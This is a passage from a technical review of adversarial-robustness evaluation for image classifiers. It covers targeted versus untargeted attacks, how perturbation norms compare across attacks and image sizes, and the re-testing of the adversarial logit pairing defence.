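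The attack's settings probably explain why the perturbations in this table are barely larger for a chosen label than for any wrong label. BIM changes nearly every colour value at each step because it uses only the gradient's sign. If every value of a 224×224 image changed by 0.01, the L2 norm would be 3.9. Some of BIM's steps cancel out, which reduces the norm to about 2.

An experiment can fail to show how much larger a perturbation a chosen label needs if the attack's smallest setting is already more than most labels require. Weng and colleagues chose the limit ε for each photograph from eight values, the smallest of which was 0.01. On MobileNet, the average L∞ norm was 0.010 for all three kinds of target, so the smallest limit was evidently enough for nearly every photograph. A runner-up label might have needed only a third of that, but the experiment tried no smaller limit. Carlini and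 Wagner's L∞ attack reached random labels on Inception v3 with an average norm of 0.006.

An attack that works well without a target may also fail almost completely when given one. Su and colleagues found that the one-step fast gradient sign method reached a random target less than 3% of the time at every setting they tried. Larger steps made it less successful, although they helped the untargeted version. A long step in a straight line can easily overshoot the target's region, but an untargeted attack succeeds if it ends in the region of any wrong label. The iterative version, with only ten smaller steps, reliably reached its targets on all 18 models.

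### Figures from 2025 and 2026

Recent measurements on ImageNet also show a large gap, but they come mostly from attacks that see only the model's label. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, tested such attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Their target was the next label in ImageNet's list, which is often a related category. These are HopSkipJump's average L2 norms on ViT, a vision transformer:

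| Queries | Untargeted | Chosen label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37.8 | 61.5 | 1.6 |
| 2,000 | 19.4 | 44.9 | 2.3 |
| 5,000 | 9.0 | 23.9 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 5.6 | 14.2 | 2.5 |

The ratio after 10,000 queries is close to the one from the older gradient-based tests, but here it partly reflects targeted runs that had not yet converged. These runs start from a distant photograph of the target class, and another 10,000 queries reduced their norm from 14.2 to 8.9. Their norms are therefore probably looser upper bounds than the untargeted ones.

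The same tests show that attacks may rank differently when the attacker chooses the label than when any wrong label will do. The table gives the average perturbation norm for four attacks on ViT after 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Untargeted | Chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 5.64 | 14.15 |
| Sign-OPT | 4.57 | 13.87 |
| Prior-Sign-OPT, two helper networks | 3.97 | 12.15 |
| Prior-OPT, two helper networks | 3.61 | 17.12 |

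Prior-OPT did best without a target and worst with one. All of the attacks except HopSkipJump search for the direction of the nearest wrong answer. Prior-OPT and Prior-Sign-OPT also use the gradients of other networks, called helpers here. A direction that leads to the chosen label in ViT may lead to a different label in a helper, so Ma and colleagues have to give the helper a substitute target. That may make its gradients less useful, and Prior-OPT gives them more weight than Prior-Sign-OPT does.

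For adversarially trained ImageNet models, the leading gradient-based evaluations no longer measure how much harder it is to force a chosen label than any wrong label. Scionis and colleagues use target labels only to guide the search for any wrong label, and their method never allots more queries to a less likely label than to a more likely one.

The closest evidence on adversarially trained models comes from CIFAR-10. In 2021, Pintor and colleagues reported median L2 norms for their FMN attack on three such models. The medians were 1.03, 1.21 and 1.38 for targeted attacks, and 0.61, 0.69 and 0.91 for untargeted ones. The ratios are between 1.5 and 1.8, lower than those for ordinary ImageNet networks. It would be risky to apply them to robust ImageNet models, because ImageNet has 111 times as many wrong labels per image.

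### Comparing attacks at the same label

DeepFool's perturbations on Inception v3 had an average L2 norm of 0.91. Because DeepFool could stop at any wrong label, this should be compared with Carlini and Wagner's untargeted figure of 0.32. Comparing it with 0.96, their average for random target labels, would make DeepFool look slightly better than their attack.

A fair comparison therefore gives both attacks the same goal. If the attacks are targeted, they should also be given the same target label for each photograph. Using the same rule, such as "a random wrong label", is not enough if each attack draws its own labels. In the three-label example, the size of the perturbation needed to reach a random label has a standard deviation of 0.41. Over 100 photographs, the average sizes for two equally good attacks with separate draws would typically differ by about 0.06, or 6%, through luck alone.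 Giving both attacks the same labels removes this source of error and takes no extra work.

The other conditions are:

- **The same photographs and model.** Su and colleagues drew on a common set of 1,000 photographs for all 18 models and excluded those that the model in question got wrong. They then repeated the comparison on the 327 photographs that every model classified correctly, and found the same trends.
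- **The same pixel scale and image size.** The factor of 255 between the two common pixel scales is far larger than any difference between targets. Su and colleagues divided L2 norms by the number of pixels because their models took different input sizes.
- **The same amount of computation.** HopSkipJump's own results on ViT differ by more than a third between 10,000 and 20,000 queries. For label-only attacks, the starting image matters too, and Ma and colleagues gave every method the same one for each target class.
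- **The same confidence margin.** A larger margin usually raises the norm, and even a fixed one is unequal between models, because some networks produce larger logits than others. Su and colleagues found that a margin of 40 made attacks on one small MobileNet fail almost every time, although it was among the easiest models to fool by norm.

Pintor and colleagues note that different untargeted attacks may end at different labels, which can explain some of the differences in norm between them. In one CIFAR-10 example, most of the attacks changed the label of a ship image to airplane, while FMN changed it to dog with a much smaller perturbation.

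This counts in FMN's favour, since finding the nearest wrong label is part of an untargeted attack's task. But the result does not show that FMN is better at shortening a perturbation once the label is settled. In the three-label example, one attack might reach B with a norm of 1.0, the smallest possible for that label, while another might reach A with a norm of 0.6, 20% more than necessary. The second attack has the better untargeted result, although the first came closer to the minimum norm for the label it reached. An evaluator can separate the two abilities by recording the final labels and then running both attacks with the same target.

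### Failures have to count

An average taken only over successes can reward an attack for failing, as noted earlier. Suppose that two attacks have the same targets on five photographs:

| Photograph | Attack S | Attack W |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.0 | fails |
| 4 | 1.6 | fails |
| 5 | 2.4 | fails |
| Mean of successes | 1.20 | 0.65 |
| Median, with failures as infinite | 1.0 | infinite |

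Attack S succeeded on all five photographs, and its perturbations were smaller than W's on the two where W also succeeded. W still looks almost twice as good when the attacks are compared by mean perturbation size.

Carlini and Wagner tested one penalty with three ways of keeping pixel values in range. On the hardest MNIST targets, the first way succeeded 18% of the time, and its successes had an average norm of 2.93. The other two succeeded 40% and 53% of the time, with average norms of 10.22 and 18.90. Some of the larger norms may reflect perturbations that were larger than necessary, but the averages cover different sets of images, so they can't separate that from the greater difficulty of the extra images. This problem doesn't affect the L2 figures for ImageNet from Carlini and Wagner or from Weng and colleagues, because those attacks always succeeded.

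Pintor and colleagues avoid the problem by using medians and treating every failure as an infinitely large perturbation. The median is then the norm at which the attack has fooled the model on half the images, and failures can't lower it. If the attack fails on more than half the images, the median is infinite.

They also count the perturbation size as zero for any image the model gets wrong before the attack. This is fine for comparing attacks on the same model, but it can distort comparisons between models. For a model with 80% accuracy, the overall median falls at the 37.5th percentile of the images it originally classified correctly, compared with the 50th for a model with perfect accuracy. Testing only on images the model originally classified correctly removes this difference.

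A median also doesn't show how large the norms are in the harder half of the images. An attack that reaches its target on 51% of images can have the same median as one that always succeeds, so papers need to report the success rate as well.

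## Whether ImageNet attacks should be judged with or without a target

Making a model output a chosen label is harder than causing just any error, so a successful targeted attack is the stronger result for an attacker. But resisting targeted attacks is the weaker claim for a defender, because a model that can't be made to output "ostrich" may still output some other wrong label after a smaller change. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) make both points in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, which re-tests a defence whose developers had reported only targeted results.

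The three-label network from the previous section shows how much the two claims can differ. Its wrong labels A, B and C lie at distances of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 from the photograph. With a limit of 0.8, an untargeted attacker always succeeds by reaching A, while an attacker who draws a target at random succeeds a third of the time. If every photograph in a test set were like this one, the model's robust accuracy would be 0%, yet its developer could truthfully report that two thirds of targeted attacks failed.

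A targeted attack also has two possible scores. The success rate is the share of images that receive the target label, and the accuracy is the share that keep the correct one. The two need not add up to 100%, because an attack can miss its target and still cause an error. In *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025) ran five attacks on three ImageNet networks. One test used as its target the label whose name was least similar to the correct one according to CLIP, a model trained on pictures and text. On average, the attacks reached that target on 39% of the images but changed the label on 77%, so the success rate alone leaves out about half of the errors.

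### The case for a target

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used untargeted attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but random targets on ImageNet. The paper called targeted success a more meaningful measure, "especially for this dataset". The usual explanation is that many ImageNet labels are closely related. *Making Better Mistakes* (2019) notes that ImageNet's creators built it from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree by meaning. In that tree, 130 of the 1,000 labels are canines, most of them breeds of dog. An untargeted attack can therefore succeed by changing the predicted label from one breed to another that many people would also confuse with it. In the example described earlier, DeepFool similarly changed the label from goose to albatross.

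Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, measured how common such swaps are. They used PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack to alter 19,025 validation photographs that seven networks all classified correctly, then tested the altered images on networks other than the one used to make them. This gave 289,244 examples that fooled a second network.

Of these, 71.1% received one of the five labels that the second network had rated most likely for the original photograph. The correct label was one of those five, so these errors fell on only four of the 999 wrong labels for each photograph. Many errors also stayed within the same branch of WordNet. The last column below shows how often that would happen if all 999 wrong labels were equally likely.

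| Group | Labels in group | Errors that stayed in the group | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Wheeled vehicles | 43 | 58.6% | 4.2% |
| Snakes | 17 | 53.1% | 1.6% |
| Musical instruments | 26 | 38.6% | 2.5% |
| Buildings | 14 | 19.3% | 1.3% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Dogs and their relatives appear in 13% of the original photographs but account for 18% of the transferred examples, and in about one in six of all successes, the model mistakes one canine for another. An attack's untargeted success rate on ImageNet therefore depends partly on how many dogs are in the sample.

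The figures for mechanisms complicate the argument, because only 1.6% of those errors stayed in the group, yet 63.8% fell within the network's original top five. A network's second guess can therefore differ greatly in meaning from the correct label. For instance, it may name another object in the same photograph. Ozbulak and colleagues call a large share of untargeted successes "plausible misclassifications", a description that fits animals much better than manufactured objects.

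Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to other attacks. The PGD limit was 38/255, nearly ten times the usual 4/255, because Ozbulak and colleagues wanted many examples that transferred. The results also cover only transfer from one network to another. Each attack aimed at a chosen label on the first network, but chosen labels carry over to a second network far less often than errors in general do, so most of the errors were probably by-products of a push towards some other label. A direct untargeted attack pushes the image towards a nearby decision boundary of the network it is attacking, so it might produce a larger or smaller share of errors that land on closely related labels.

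Whether it matters that a model mistakes one breed for another depends on why someone is running the test. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the example of malware detection, where a defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless ones. But they also list reasons for testing that involve no attacker, such as measuring a model's worst-case behavior, and for that purpose confusing two breeds counts as a failure.

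### Adversarial logit pairing

The best-known dispute over targeted evaluation concerns a defence from March 2018. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, extended adversarial training with a second penalty. For each training photograph x and its adversarial version x′, they added

λ · (squared difference between the logits for x and the logits for x′)

to the usual training loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary adversarial training asks the network to give both pictures the same label. The extra term also asks it to give them similar scores for every other label.

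Kannan and colleagues reported that an Inception v3 network trained this way kept 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under white-box attacks of up to 16/255. Their version of adversarial training without the penalty kept 3.9%, and the best earlier defence kept 1.5%. They reported only targeted attacks on ImageNet, citing the advice from Athalye and colleagues, and trained the network only on targeted examples. Their attacks aimed at either a random label or the least likely one, and took at most ten steps.

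In July, Engstrom and colleagues tested a ResNet that the developers had released. They ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps, once with random targets and once without. All figures below use a perturbation limit of 16/255.

| Test | Goal | Attack steps | Accuracy | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kannan and colleagues | Random or least-likely label | up to 10 | 27.9% | not given |
| Engstrom and colleagues | Random label | up to 1,000 | 0.6% | 98.6% |
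| Engstrom and colleagues | Any wrong label | up to 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The developers accepted the result for the released network but told Engstrom and colleagues that the 27.9% came from other, unreleased models. The first row therefore describes different networks from the other two, which may explain some of the difference.

### Too few steps or too weak a goal

The collapse of this defence gives little support to the idea that targeted tests mislead. In the re-test, accuracy was already down from 27.9% to 0.6% with a random target, and dropping the target lowered it by only another half a percentage point. Almost all of the fall must have come from the longer search or from the change of network.

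Engstrom and colleagues found that raising the number of attack steps from 20, the default in the developers' own evaluation code, to 100 reduced accuracy significantly. Each step of the original attacks changed a colour value by at most 2 of the 255 levels, so ten steps could change it by at most 20. A value whose random starting point was 16 levels below the original could therefore rise to only 4 above it, although the limit allowed 16. Engstrom and colleagues also found that the defence sometimes made the loss surface bumpier near the photograph, which slows gradient descent without making the network much safer.

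However, the re-test was unlikely to show what difference the goal makes, because both kinds of attack succeeded almost every time at four times the usual ImageNet limit. The difference would be easier to see at a smaller limit, where an attack can reach only some labels, as in the three-label example.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, varied the search and the target separately. They used Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version with 200 labels and 64×64 images, and tested another network that Kannan and colleagues had released. These are its accuracies at 16/255:

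| Search | Random target | Least-likely target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 31.8% | 38.3% |
| 400 steps, each twice as large | 10.0% | 14.8% |
| The same, from 100 starting points | 3.6% | 4.2% |

With the same rule for choosing the target, a stronger search cut accuracy from 31.8% to 3.6%. Switching from the least-likely label to a random one changed accuracy by 6.5 points under the weak search but only 0.6 points under the strongest. Mosbach and colleagues did not run untargeted attacks on this network, so the table compares a hard target with an easier one but omits the easiest goal, which is to cause any misclassification.

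The weak goal of reaching a chosen label may have done more harm in training than in testing. Engstrom and colleagues objected that adversarial training calls for the perturbation that raises the loss most, which may not be the one aimed at a chosen label. Mosbach and colleagues checked this by training networks on equal parts ordinary and adversarial images. Under their strongest random-target attack, the network trained on untargeted examples kept 17.9% accuracy, compared with 9.4% for the one trained on least-likely targets. Under the ten-step attack, the untargeted network scored lower, at 23.1% against 25.1%, so a developer who relied on that shorter test would have picked the network that was weaker under the strongest attack.

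Untargeted training did not always do better. When the networks trained on adversarial images alone, the targeted version kept 16.3% accuracy under attack and the untargeted version 12.5%. But that untargeted network classified only 19.6% of unaltered images correctly, which limited how well it could do under attack.

In a version of their paper dated 31 July 2018, Athalye and colleagues amended their advice, adding that showing robustness against untargeted attacks is the harder task for a defender. The following February, people from both sides of the dispute, including Kurakin and Goodfellow, signed the guidelines by Carlini and colleagues. The guidelines recommend running both targeted and untargeted attacks and stating which kind produced each result. They also recommend doubling the number of steps to check that the success rate doesn't rise, since hardly any realistic attacker could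 run 100 steps but not 1,000. They list the check on steps among the common pitfalls and the check on targeted and untargeted attacks among those that matter less often, which agrees with the evidence from logit pairing.

### How to choose the target

Random targets are simple and avoid favouring labels closely related to the correct one. For a photograph of a dog, a random wrong label is another canine only 13% of the time. The least-likely label is meant to be a harder test, but it depends on the network as well as the photograph. Filus and Cruz-Duarte object that this label may reflect a background pattern or a second object in the picture, which makes it hard to explain why it came last. The least-likely label will also often differ between two networks, in which case a comparison between them uses different targets for the same photograph.

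The least-likely label isn't always the harder target. Mosbach and colleagues' network with half-and-half untargeted training kept 17.9% accuracy against random targets but 15.5% against least-likely ones. Accuracy counts any wrong label as an error, whether or not it is the target, but these results show that pushing towards the least-likely label can sometimes do more damage.

Filus and Cruz-Duarte propose choosing targets by meaning instead. They use WordNet or a language model to compare label names, and record the most and least similar wrong label for each correct one. These targets are the same for every photograph with a given correct label and for every network tested. The average success rate was 46% to 56% for the most similar labels and 39% to 44% for the least similar, depending on the source used to measure similarity.

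The gap is modest, perhaps because the averages combine strong attacks with the one-step fast gradient sign method, which seldom reaches a chosen label. Similarity of names is also only a rough guide to how close two labels are inside a network. WordNet has the further drawback of giving many distant labels the same score, so a sorting program may choose the "least similar" one by its position in a list.

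### Trying many targets for each image

An evaluator can also attack each photograph several times with different targets, as AutoAttack does. This can find more errors than a single untargeted attack. Carlini and colleagues suggest one reason is that many untargeted attacks work by lowering the correct label's score, while targeted ones raise another label's score.

The meaning of the result depends on how the evaluator combines the runs. If an image counts as fooled when any of its targets works, the success rate in the three-label example with a limit of 0.8 is 33% with one random target, 67% with two different ones and 100% with all three, at which point the test is untargeted. If the evaluator reports the average share of targets reached, the figure stays at 33% however many targets are tried, and extra targets only make it more precise. Evaluators who use several targets should state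 which figure they report.

### Counting only errors outside the group

Another option is to leave the label open but ignore near misses. Let G(y) be the set of labels in the same group as the correct label y. The attack succeeds only if

f(x + δ) is not in G(y).

For a dog, with all canines as the group, this rules out 129 wrong labels and leaves 870. The smallest perturbation that moves the image out of the group is at least as large as the untargeted minimum and at most as large as the minimum for any particular target outside the group. In the three-label example, if A belongs to the same group as the correct label, the attacker has to reach B, at a distance of 1.0.

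Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez (2021) built attacks on this principle in *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*. They measured an error's severity by how far up a tree of labels one must go to reach a branch containing both the correct label and the wrong one. Their data came from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, with 1,010 classes arranged in an eight-level tree of biological descent. An attack that tried to move each image out of its branch caused the most severe errors but succeeded least often of the three kinds they designed. An attack confined to labels near the correct one reduced accuracy the most, and at some settings it beat ordinary PGD.

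The difficulty is deciding how to draw the groups. Labelling a dog as a cat leaves the canine group but stays inside the mammal group, so an evaluator who chooses the wider group gets a lower success rate from the same images. For mechanisms, nearly all errors leave the group anyway, so requiring them to do so adds little. Confusing two classes that are close in WordNet can also be harmful. ImageNet's snakes include rattlesnakes and garter snakes, and mistaking one for the other could endanger a hiker. A group chosen for a particular use, such as "venomous snakes", would be more informative than a branch of WordNet.

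### What recent evaluations do

Tests of defended ImageNet models now generally count any error as a success for the attack. RobustBench does so through AutoAttack, as do the ensembles that Scionis and colleagues published in 2026. A 2025 survey by Guo and colleagues likewise defines the main measure of success against a classifier as the share of adversarial examples that cause a misclassification. This measure suits a defender's claim, which has to cover every kind of error.

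Papers that propose attacks are more varied. In 2025, Ma and colleagues reported targeted and untargeted results separately for their label-only attacks. *Dual-Flow* (2025) covers attacks that can target many different labels and transfer to unseen networks. It reports their success on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and on a common test set of 1,000.

Models that describe pictures in free text have no fixed list of labels, so reaching a target is a matter of degree. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) scores the similarity between a model's descriptions of the altered image and a target image from 0 to 1, and counts an attack as successful if the score is above 0.5. The paper also recalculates the success rates for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, which shows how much an attack's result depends on the threshold. ImageNet evaluations could similarly report success for progressively wider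 groups of labels.

### The smallest change and the mildest error

All of these choices trade the size of the perturbation against the seriousness of the mistake. The nearest boundary often belongs to a label that the network already had difficulty distinguishing from the correct one, and on ImageNet such a label is often closely related to it. Likewise, in the wildlife experiments, the attack that caused the most severe errors was also the least successful within a fixed limit.

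The tendency has exceptions. In the ship example from Pintor and colleagues, the smallest perturbation led to "dog", not "airplane". For mechanisms on ImageNet, even the wrong labels that the network ranked highest usually had little to do with the correct one. An evaluator therefore can't infer how serious an error is from the norm alone and has to record the label as well. But when two untargeted attacks differ slightly in average norm, the one with the lower average may simply have caused more confusions between dog breeds.

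## Whether the same norm means the same thing at different image sizes

An L2 norm of 3 is a root-mean-square change of about 7 of the 255 steps at 64×64 pixels, 2 steps at 224×224 and 1.5 steps at 299×299, so the same norm means a weaker change in a larger image. Multiplying the norm by the ratio of the two images' side lengths gives the norm that would change the pixels equally at the other size. This scaling doesn't predict the norm an attack needs, which in most experiments grows with the image but more slowly than the side length.

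### Enlarging a picture without changing it

Suppose we enlarge an image and its perturbation by replacing each pixel with a 2×2 block of identical pixels. Each squared change now appears four times, so the perturbation's L2 norm doubles. The root-mean-square change stays the same because the number of values, n, also grows fourfold. With b×b blocks, the L2 norm grows by a factor of b.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* that the limits of robustness scale in the same way. Perturbations of norm ε fool every possible classifier of the small pictures on a given share of them if and only if perturbations of norm bε fool every possible classifier of the enlarged pictures on the same share.

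A classifier for enlarged images can label a small image after its pixels are repeated, which turns a perturbation of norm ε into one of norm bε. A classifier for small images can label an enlarged image after each block is averaged, which turns a perturbation of norm bε into one of norm at most ε. Adding pixels without adding detail therefore doesn't change how vulnerable a classifier is to perturbations scaled in this way, provided it makes the best use of those pixels.

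Other ways of adding pixels need a different correction. A grey border three pixels wide enlarges a 28×28 digit to 34×34. Any perturbation of the digit keeps its L2 norm, but its root-mean-square change falls by 18% because the border adds values that don't change. The root-mean-square change is therefore a fair measure across sizes only if the larger image shows the same scene in finer pixels.

Dividing the L2 norm by n, the number of values in the image, overcorrects for image size. Su and colleagues did this to compare ImageNet models with different input sizes. If every value changes by the same amount, the norm is 1.33 times as large at 299×299 as at 224×224, but n is 1.78 times as large. Dividing by n therefore makes the perturbation of the larger image look 25% smaller than that of the smaller one. Dividing by the square root of n makes the two equal.

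### Why ordinary networks lose resistance as images grow

Trained networks don't always make the best use of extra pixels. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged the MNIST digits by repeating pixels and trained a network at each size. With ordinary training, the networks for larger digits were much easier to fool. Adversarially trained networks followed the theorem, and the norm needed to fool them roughly doubled at each step from 28×28 to 56×56 to 112×112. Since the enlarged digits contain no new information, the weakness of the ordinary networks must come from their training.

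Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, traced this weakness to the weights with which networks start. Take an output that is a weighted sum of n pixel values, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of their one-step attack. If the weights kept the same size as n grew, the output would grow as well, so designers start with weights whose typical size is 1/√n. The one-step attack, which moves every value by r, then changes the output by about

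n × r × (1/√n) = r√n.

Doubling the side of the image quadruples n, so the same change per value has twice the effect.

An attack on such a network needs the same L2 norm at every image size. The best perturbation of norm ε changes the output by ε times the L2 norm of the weight vector, which is about √n × (1/√n) = 1 whatever n is. The root-mean-square change the attack needs is therefore inversely proportional to the image's side. For the best possible classifier, however, the theorem on repeated pixels implies that the root-mean-square change stays the same and the L2 norm rises in proportion to the side.

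Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved their result for a wide range of networks at the start of training. To test whether it also holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32×32 to up to 256×256 by copying pixels, and trained networks with equal numbers of parameters at each size. After ordinary training, the networks were equally accurate at all sizes, but their vulnerability to a given change per value still rose roughly with √n. Increasingly strong adversarial training weakened this dependence and eventually removed it, at about the strength where accuracy began to fall.

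Real photographs gain some detail as they get larger, but apparently little that helps tell classes apart. In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) estimated the intrinsic dimension of ImageNet's pictures of dogs and churches at three sizes, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which the pictures vary. One estimate rose from 28.9 at 64×64 to 31.3 at 320×320, while the number of colour values rose from 12,288 to 307,200. Networks trained at each size were about 99% accurate, but those trained on larger pictures were easier to fool under the same L∞ limit.

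Haldar and colleagues argue that training teaches a network little about directions in which the training images never vary, so an attacker can exploit them. For a simple two-layer network, they derived upper bounds on the perturbation needed in those directions. As the number of unused dimensions grows, the L∞ bound shrinks towards zero while the L2 bound levels off. They saw a similar pattern when they put grey borders around MNIST digits. The L2 norm needed for an attack fell at first and then levelled off, whereas it would not have fallen if the network had ignored the border.

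### Robust ImageNet models at larger test sizes

Singh and colleagues tested adversarially trained ImageNet models on images larger than those used in training. All the models had trained at 224×224, and all were most robust at 256×256 or 288×288 under an L∞ limit of 4/255. The gains over 224×224 ranged from 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points. These are the accuracies of one of their strongest models, a large ConvNeXt:

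| Test size | No attack | L∞ limit 4/255 | L∞ limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192×192 | 74.1% | 53.0% | 29.5% |
| 224×224 | 75.9% | 56.1% | 30.4% |
| 256×256 | 76.9% | 57.3% | 31.0% |
| 288×288 | 77.7% | 57.2% | 29.8% |
| 320×320 | 77.2% | 56.6% | 27.9% |

Singh and colleagues call the improvement surprising, because under an L∞ limit a larger image gives the attacker more values to change, each by as much as before. Most of the gain comes from better accuracy without an attack. With a limit of 4/255, 73.9% of the images that the model initially classified correctly survived the attack at 224×224, and 74.5% did at 256×256. At 8/255, the share fell from 40.1% at 224×224 to 36.1% at 320×320, so larger images do help the attacker once the limit is large enough.

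These results are compatible with the prediction that vulnerability grows with image size. That prediction concerns ordinary training, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues themselves found that adversarial training can remove the effect. They also trained a new network for each size, while the ConvNeXt kept the same weights at every size. The two groups agree that detail is useful. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues merged ImageNet labels into 12 classes and trained networks adversarially, those trained on the 256×256 originals balanced accuracy and robustness better than those trained on shrunken copies.

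Under the L2 norm, an evaluator first has to decide which limits are equivalent. Singh and colleagues used 2 at 224×224 and increased it in proportion to the side:

ε₂ = 2 × side / 224

This gives 2.29 at 256×256 and 3.43 at 384×384, and it keeps the permitted root-mean-square change constant. A fixed limit of 2 would allow less change per value in a larger image, so a model could look more robust only because the test was easier.

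Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the rescaled limit also has a drawback, because an attacker doesn't have to spread the change evenly. A norm of 2 is enough to switch four colour values from 0 to 1, since 2² = 4, while a norm of 3.43 is enough for eleven. The share of the image is the same, but the attacker can use more extreme values against a network that reacts strongly to a few of them. Larger images brought only marginal gains with the rescaled limit, and the most robust models stayed about equally robust even at much larger sizes. With a fixed limit, the same models would have appeared to improve, because the attacker at the larger sizes would have been allowed only some of the perturbations permitted in this test.

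### Three datasets from 64 to 400 pixels

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank large pictures to four sizes, so that each size showed the same scenes with a different amount of detail. They used three datasets, none of them ImageNet:

- **VegSeed** has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- **Food-30** has 15,000 photographs of dishes in 30 classes.
- **ResynthDB** has 17,411 artificial pictures, and the task is to tell which of ten image generators made each one.

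They combined four network designs with four kinds of protection: none, adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input, and a denoising filter. They trained each combination separately at each image size, which gave 64 networks per dataset and 192 in all. The attack was an L2 version of PGD that stopped as soon as the label changed, with a limit too large to constrain it. For each network, they recorded the mean squared error within which the attack succeeded on 90% of the images that the network had classified correctly.

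The table shows this figure for the most robust network at each size. The paper gives only the mean squared errors, so the L2 norms here are converted from them.

| Dataset | Measure | 64×64 | 128×128 | 256×256 | 400×400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | Mean squared error | 0.000667 | 0.000100 | 0.0000736 | 0.0000432 |
| VegSeed | L2 norm | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | Mean squared error | 0.000315 | 0.000149 | 0.0000865 | 0.0000566 |
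| Food-30 | L2 norm | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | Mean squared error | 0.0000711 | 0.0000375 | 0.00000648 | 0.00000328 |
| ResynthDB | L2 norm | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

On VegSeed, the error needed for an adversarial example fell 15-fold between the smallest and largest image sizes, while the L2 norm rose from 2.9 to 4.6. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude from the errors that adversarial examples become easier to construct as images grow, but someone who looked only at the L2 norms would conclude the opposite.

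Food-30 gives the cleanest comparison, because an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust network there at every image size. When the image side grew by a factor of 6.25, the L2 norm of the required perturbation grew by a factor of 2.6 and its mean squared error fell 5.6-fold. If the root-mean-square change had stayed the same, the norm would have grown by a factor of 6.25. If the norm had stayed the same, the mean squared error would have fallen 39-fold.

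The VegSeed row is less even because the most robust network was an EfficientNet at 64×64 and a ResNet-50 at the other three sizes. If the adversarially trained ResNet-50 is used at all four sizes, the L2 norm rises steadily from 1.7 to 4.6 and the error falls only 5.6-fold, almost exactly as on Food-30. Much of the 15-fold drop is therefore due to the change of network. VegSeed's test set also had only about 450 photographs, so a few difficult ones could shift the 90% figure.

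On ResynthDB, some undefended networks became easier to fool by both measures as image size increased. The undefended ResNet-50 needed an L2 norm of 0.29 at 64×64 but only 0.16 at 400×400, and its mean squared error fell about 130-fold. For the undefended MobileNet, the L2 norm fell from 0.30 to 0.20. The theory about starting weights predicts that the L2 norm stays constant, so it does not explain why the norm fell. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that image size matters more when a classifier depends on weak cues. The traces that distinguish one image generator from another are probably such cues, and shrinking a picture may remove the faintest of them.

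Results from a design that uses CLIP's image encoder cast doubt on the idea that the number of inputs explains everything. The encoder receives every picture at 224×224, whatever its original size. Yet on Food-30, attacks on the undefended version needed 6.5 times less mean squared error for 400×400 pictures than for 64×64 ones. The extra detail in the larger pictures, or the resizing itself, must therefore have contributed.

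### The cost of a chosen label as images grow

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also forced each network to give every possible wrong label in turn. The table shows how many times larger the mean squared error had to be than in the untargeted attack, averaged over target labels, with the equivalent ratio of L2 norms in brackets.

| Dataset | 64×64 | 128×128 | 256×256 | 400×400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
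| VegSeed | 3.82 (1.95) | 3.32 (1.82) | 2.17 (1.47) | 2.25 (1.50) |
| Food-30 | 3.56 (1.89) | 3.17 (1.78) | 2.92 (1.71) | 2.63 (1.62) |
| ResynthDB | 3.46 (1.86) | 2.27 (1.51) | 2.52 (1.59) | 3.90 (1.97) |

As images got larger, the extra perturbation needed for a targeted attack, relative to an untargeted one, fell steadily on Food-30 and fell overall on VegSeed, but on ResynthDB it was higher at 400×400 than at 64×64. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute the irregular figures to the tiny size of the perturbations, which makes the ratios sensitive to numerical noise. Another likely cause is that the most robust network for ResynthDB changed with image size, from a MobileNet at the two smaller sizes to an EfficientNet at 256×256 and the CLIP-based design at 400×400. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the ratio of errors for the hardest target label fell from 6.25 to 3.15 on VegSeed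 and from 5.46 to 4.41 on Food-30, but hardly changed on ResynthDB (6.46 to 6.48).

The paper also reports that the difference between the targeted and untargeted errors shrank on all three datasets, but that finding depends on the unit. On Food-30, the difference in mean squared error fell from 0.000805 to 0.0000924, while the difference in L2 norm rose from 1.7 to 3.2. Ratios of the two errors avoid this problem because both attacks use images of the same size.

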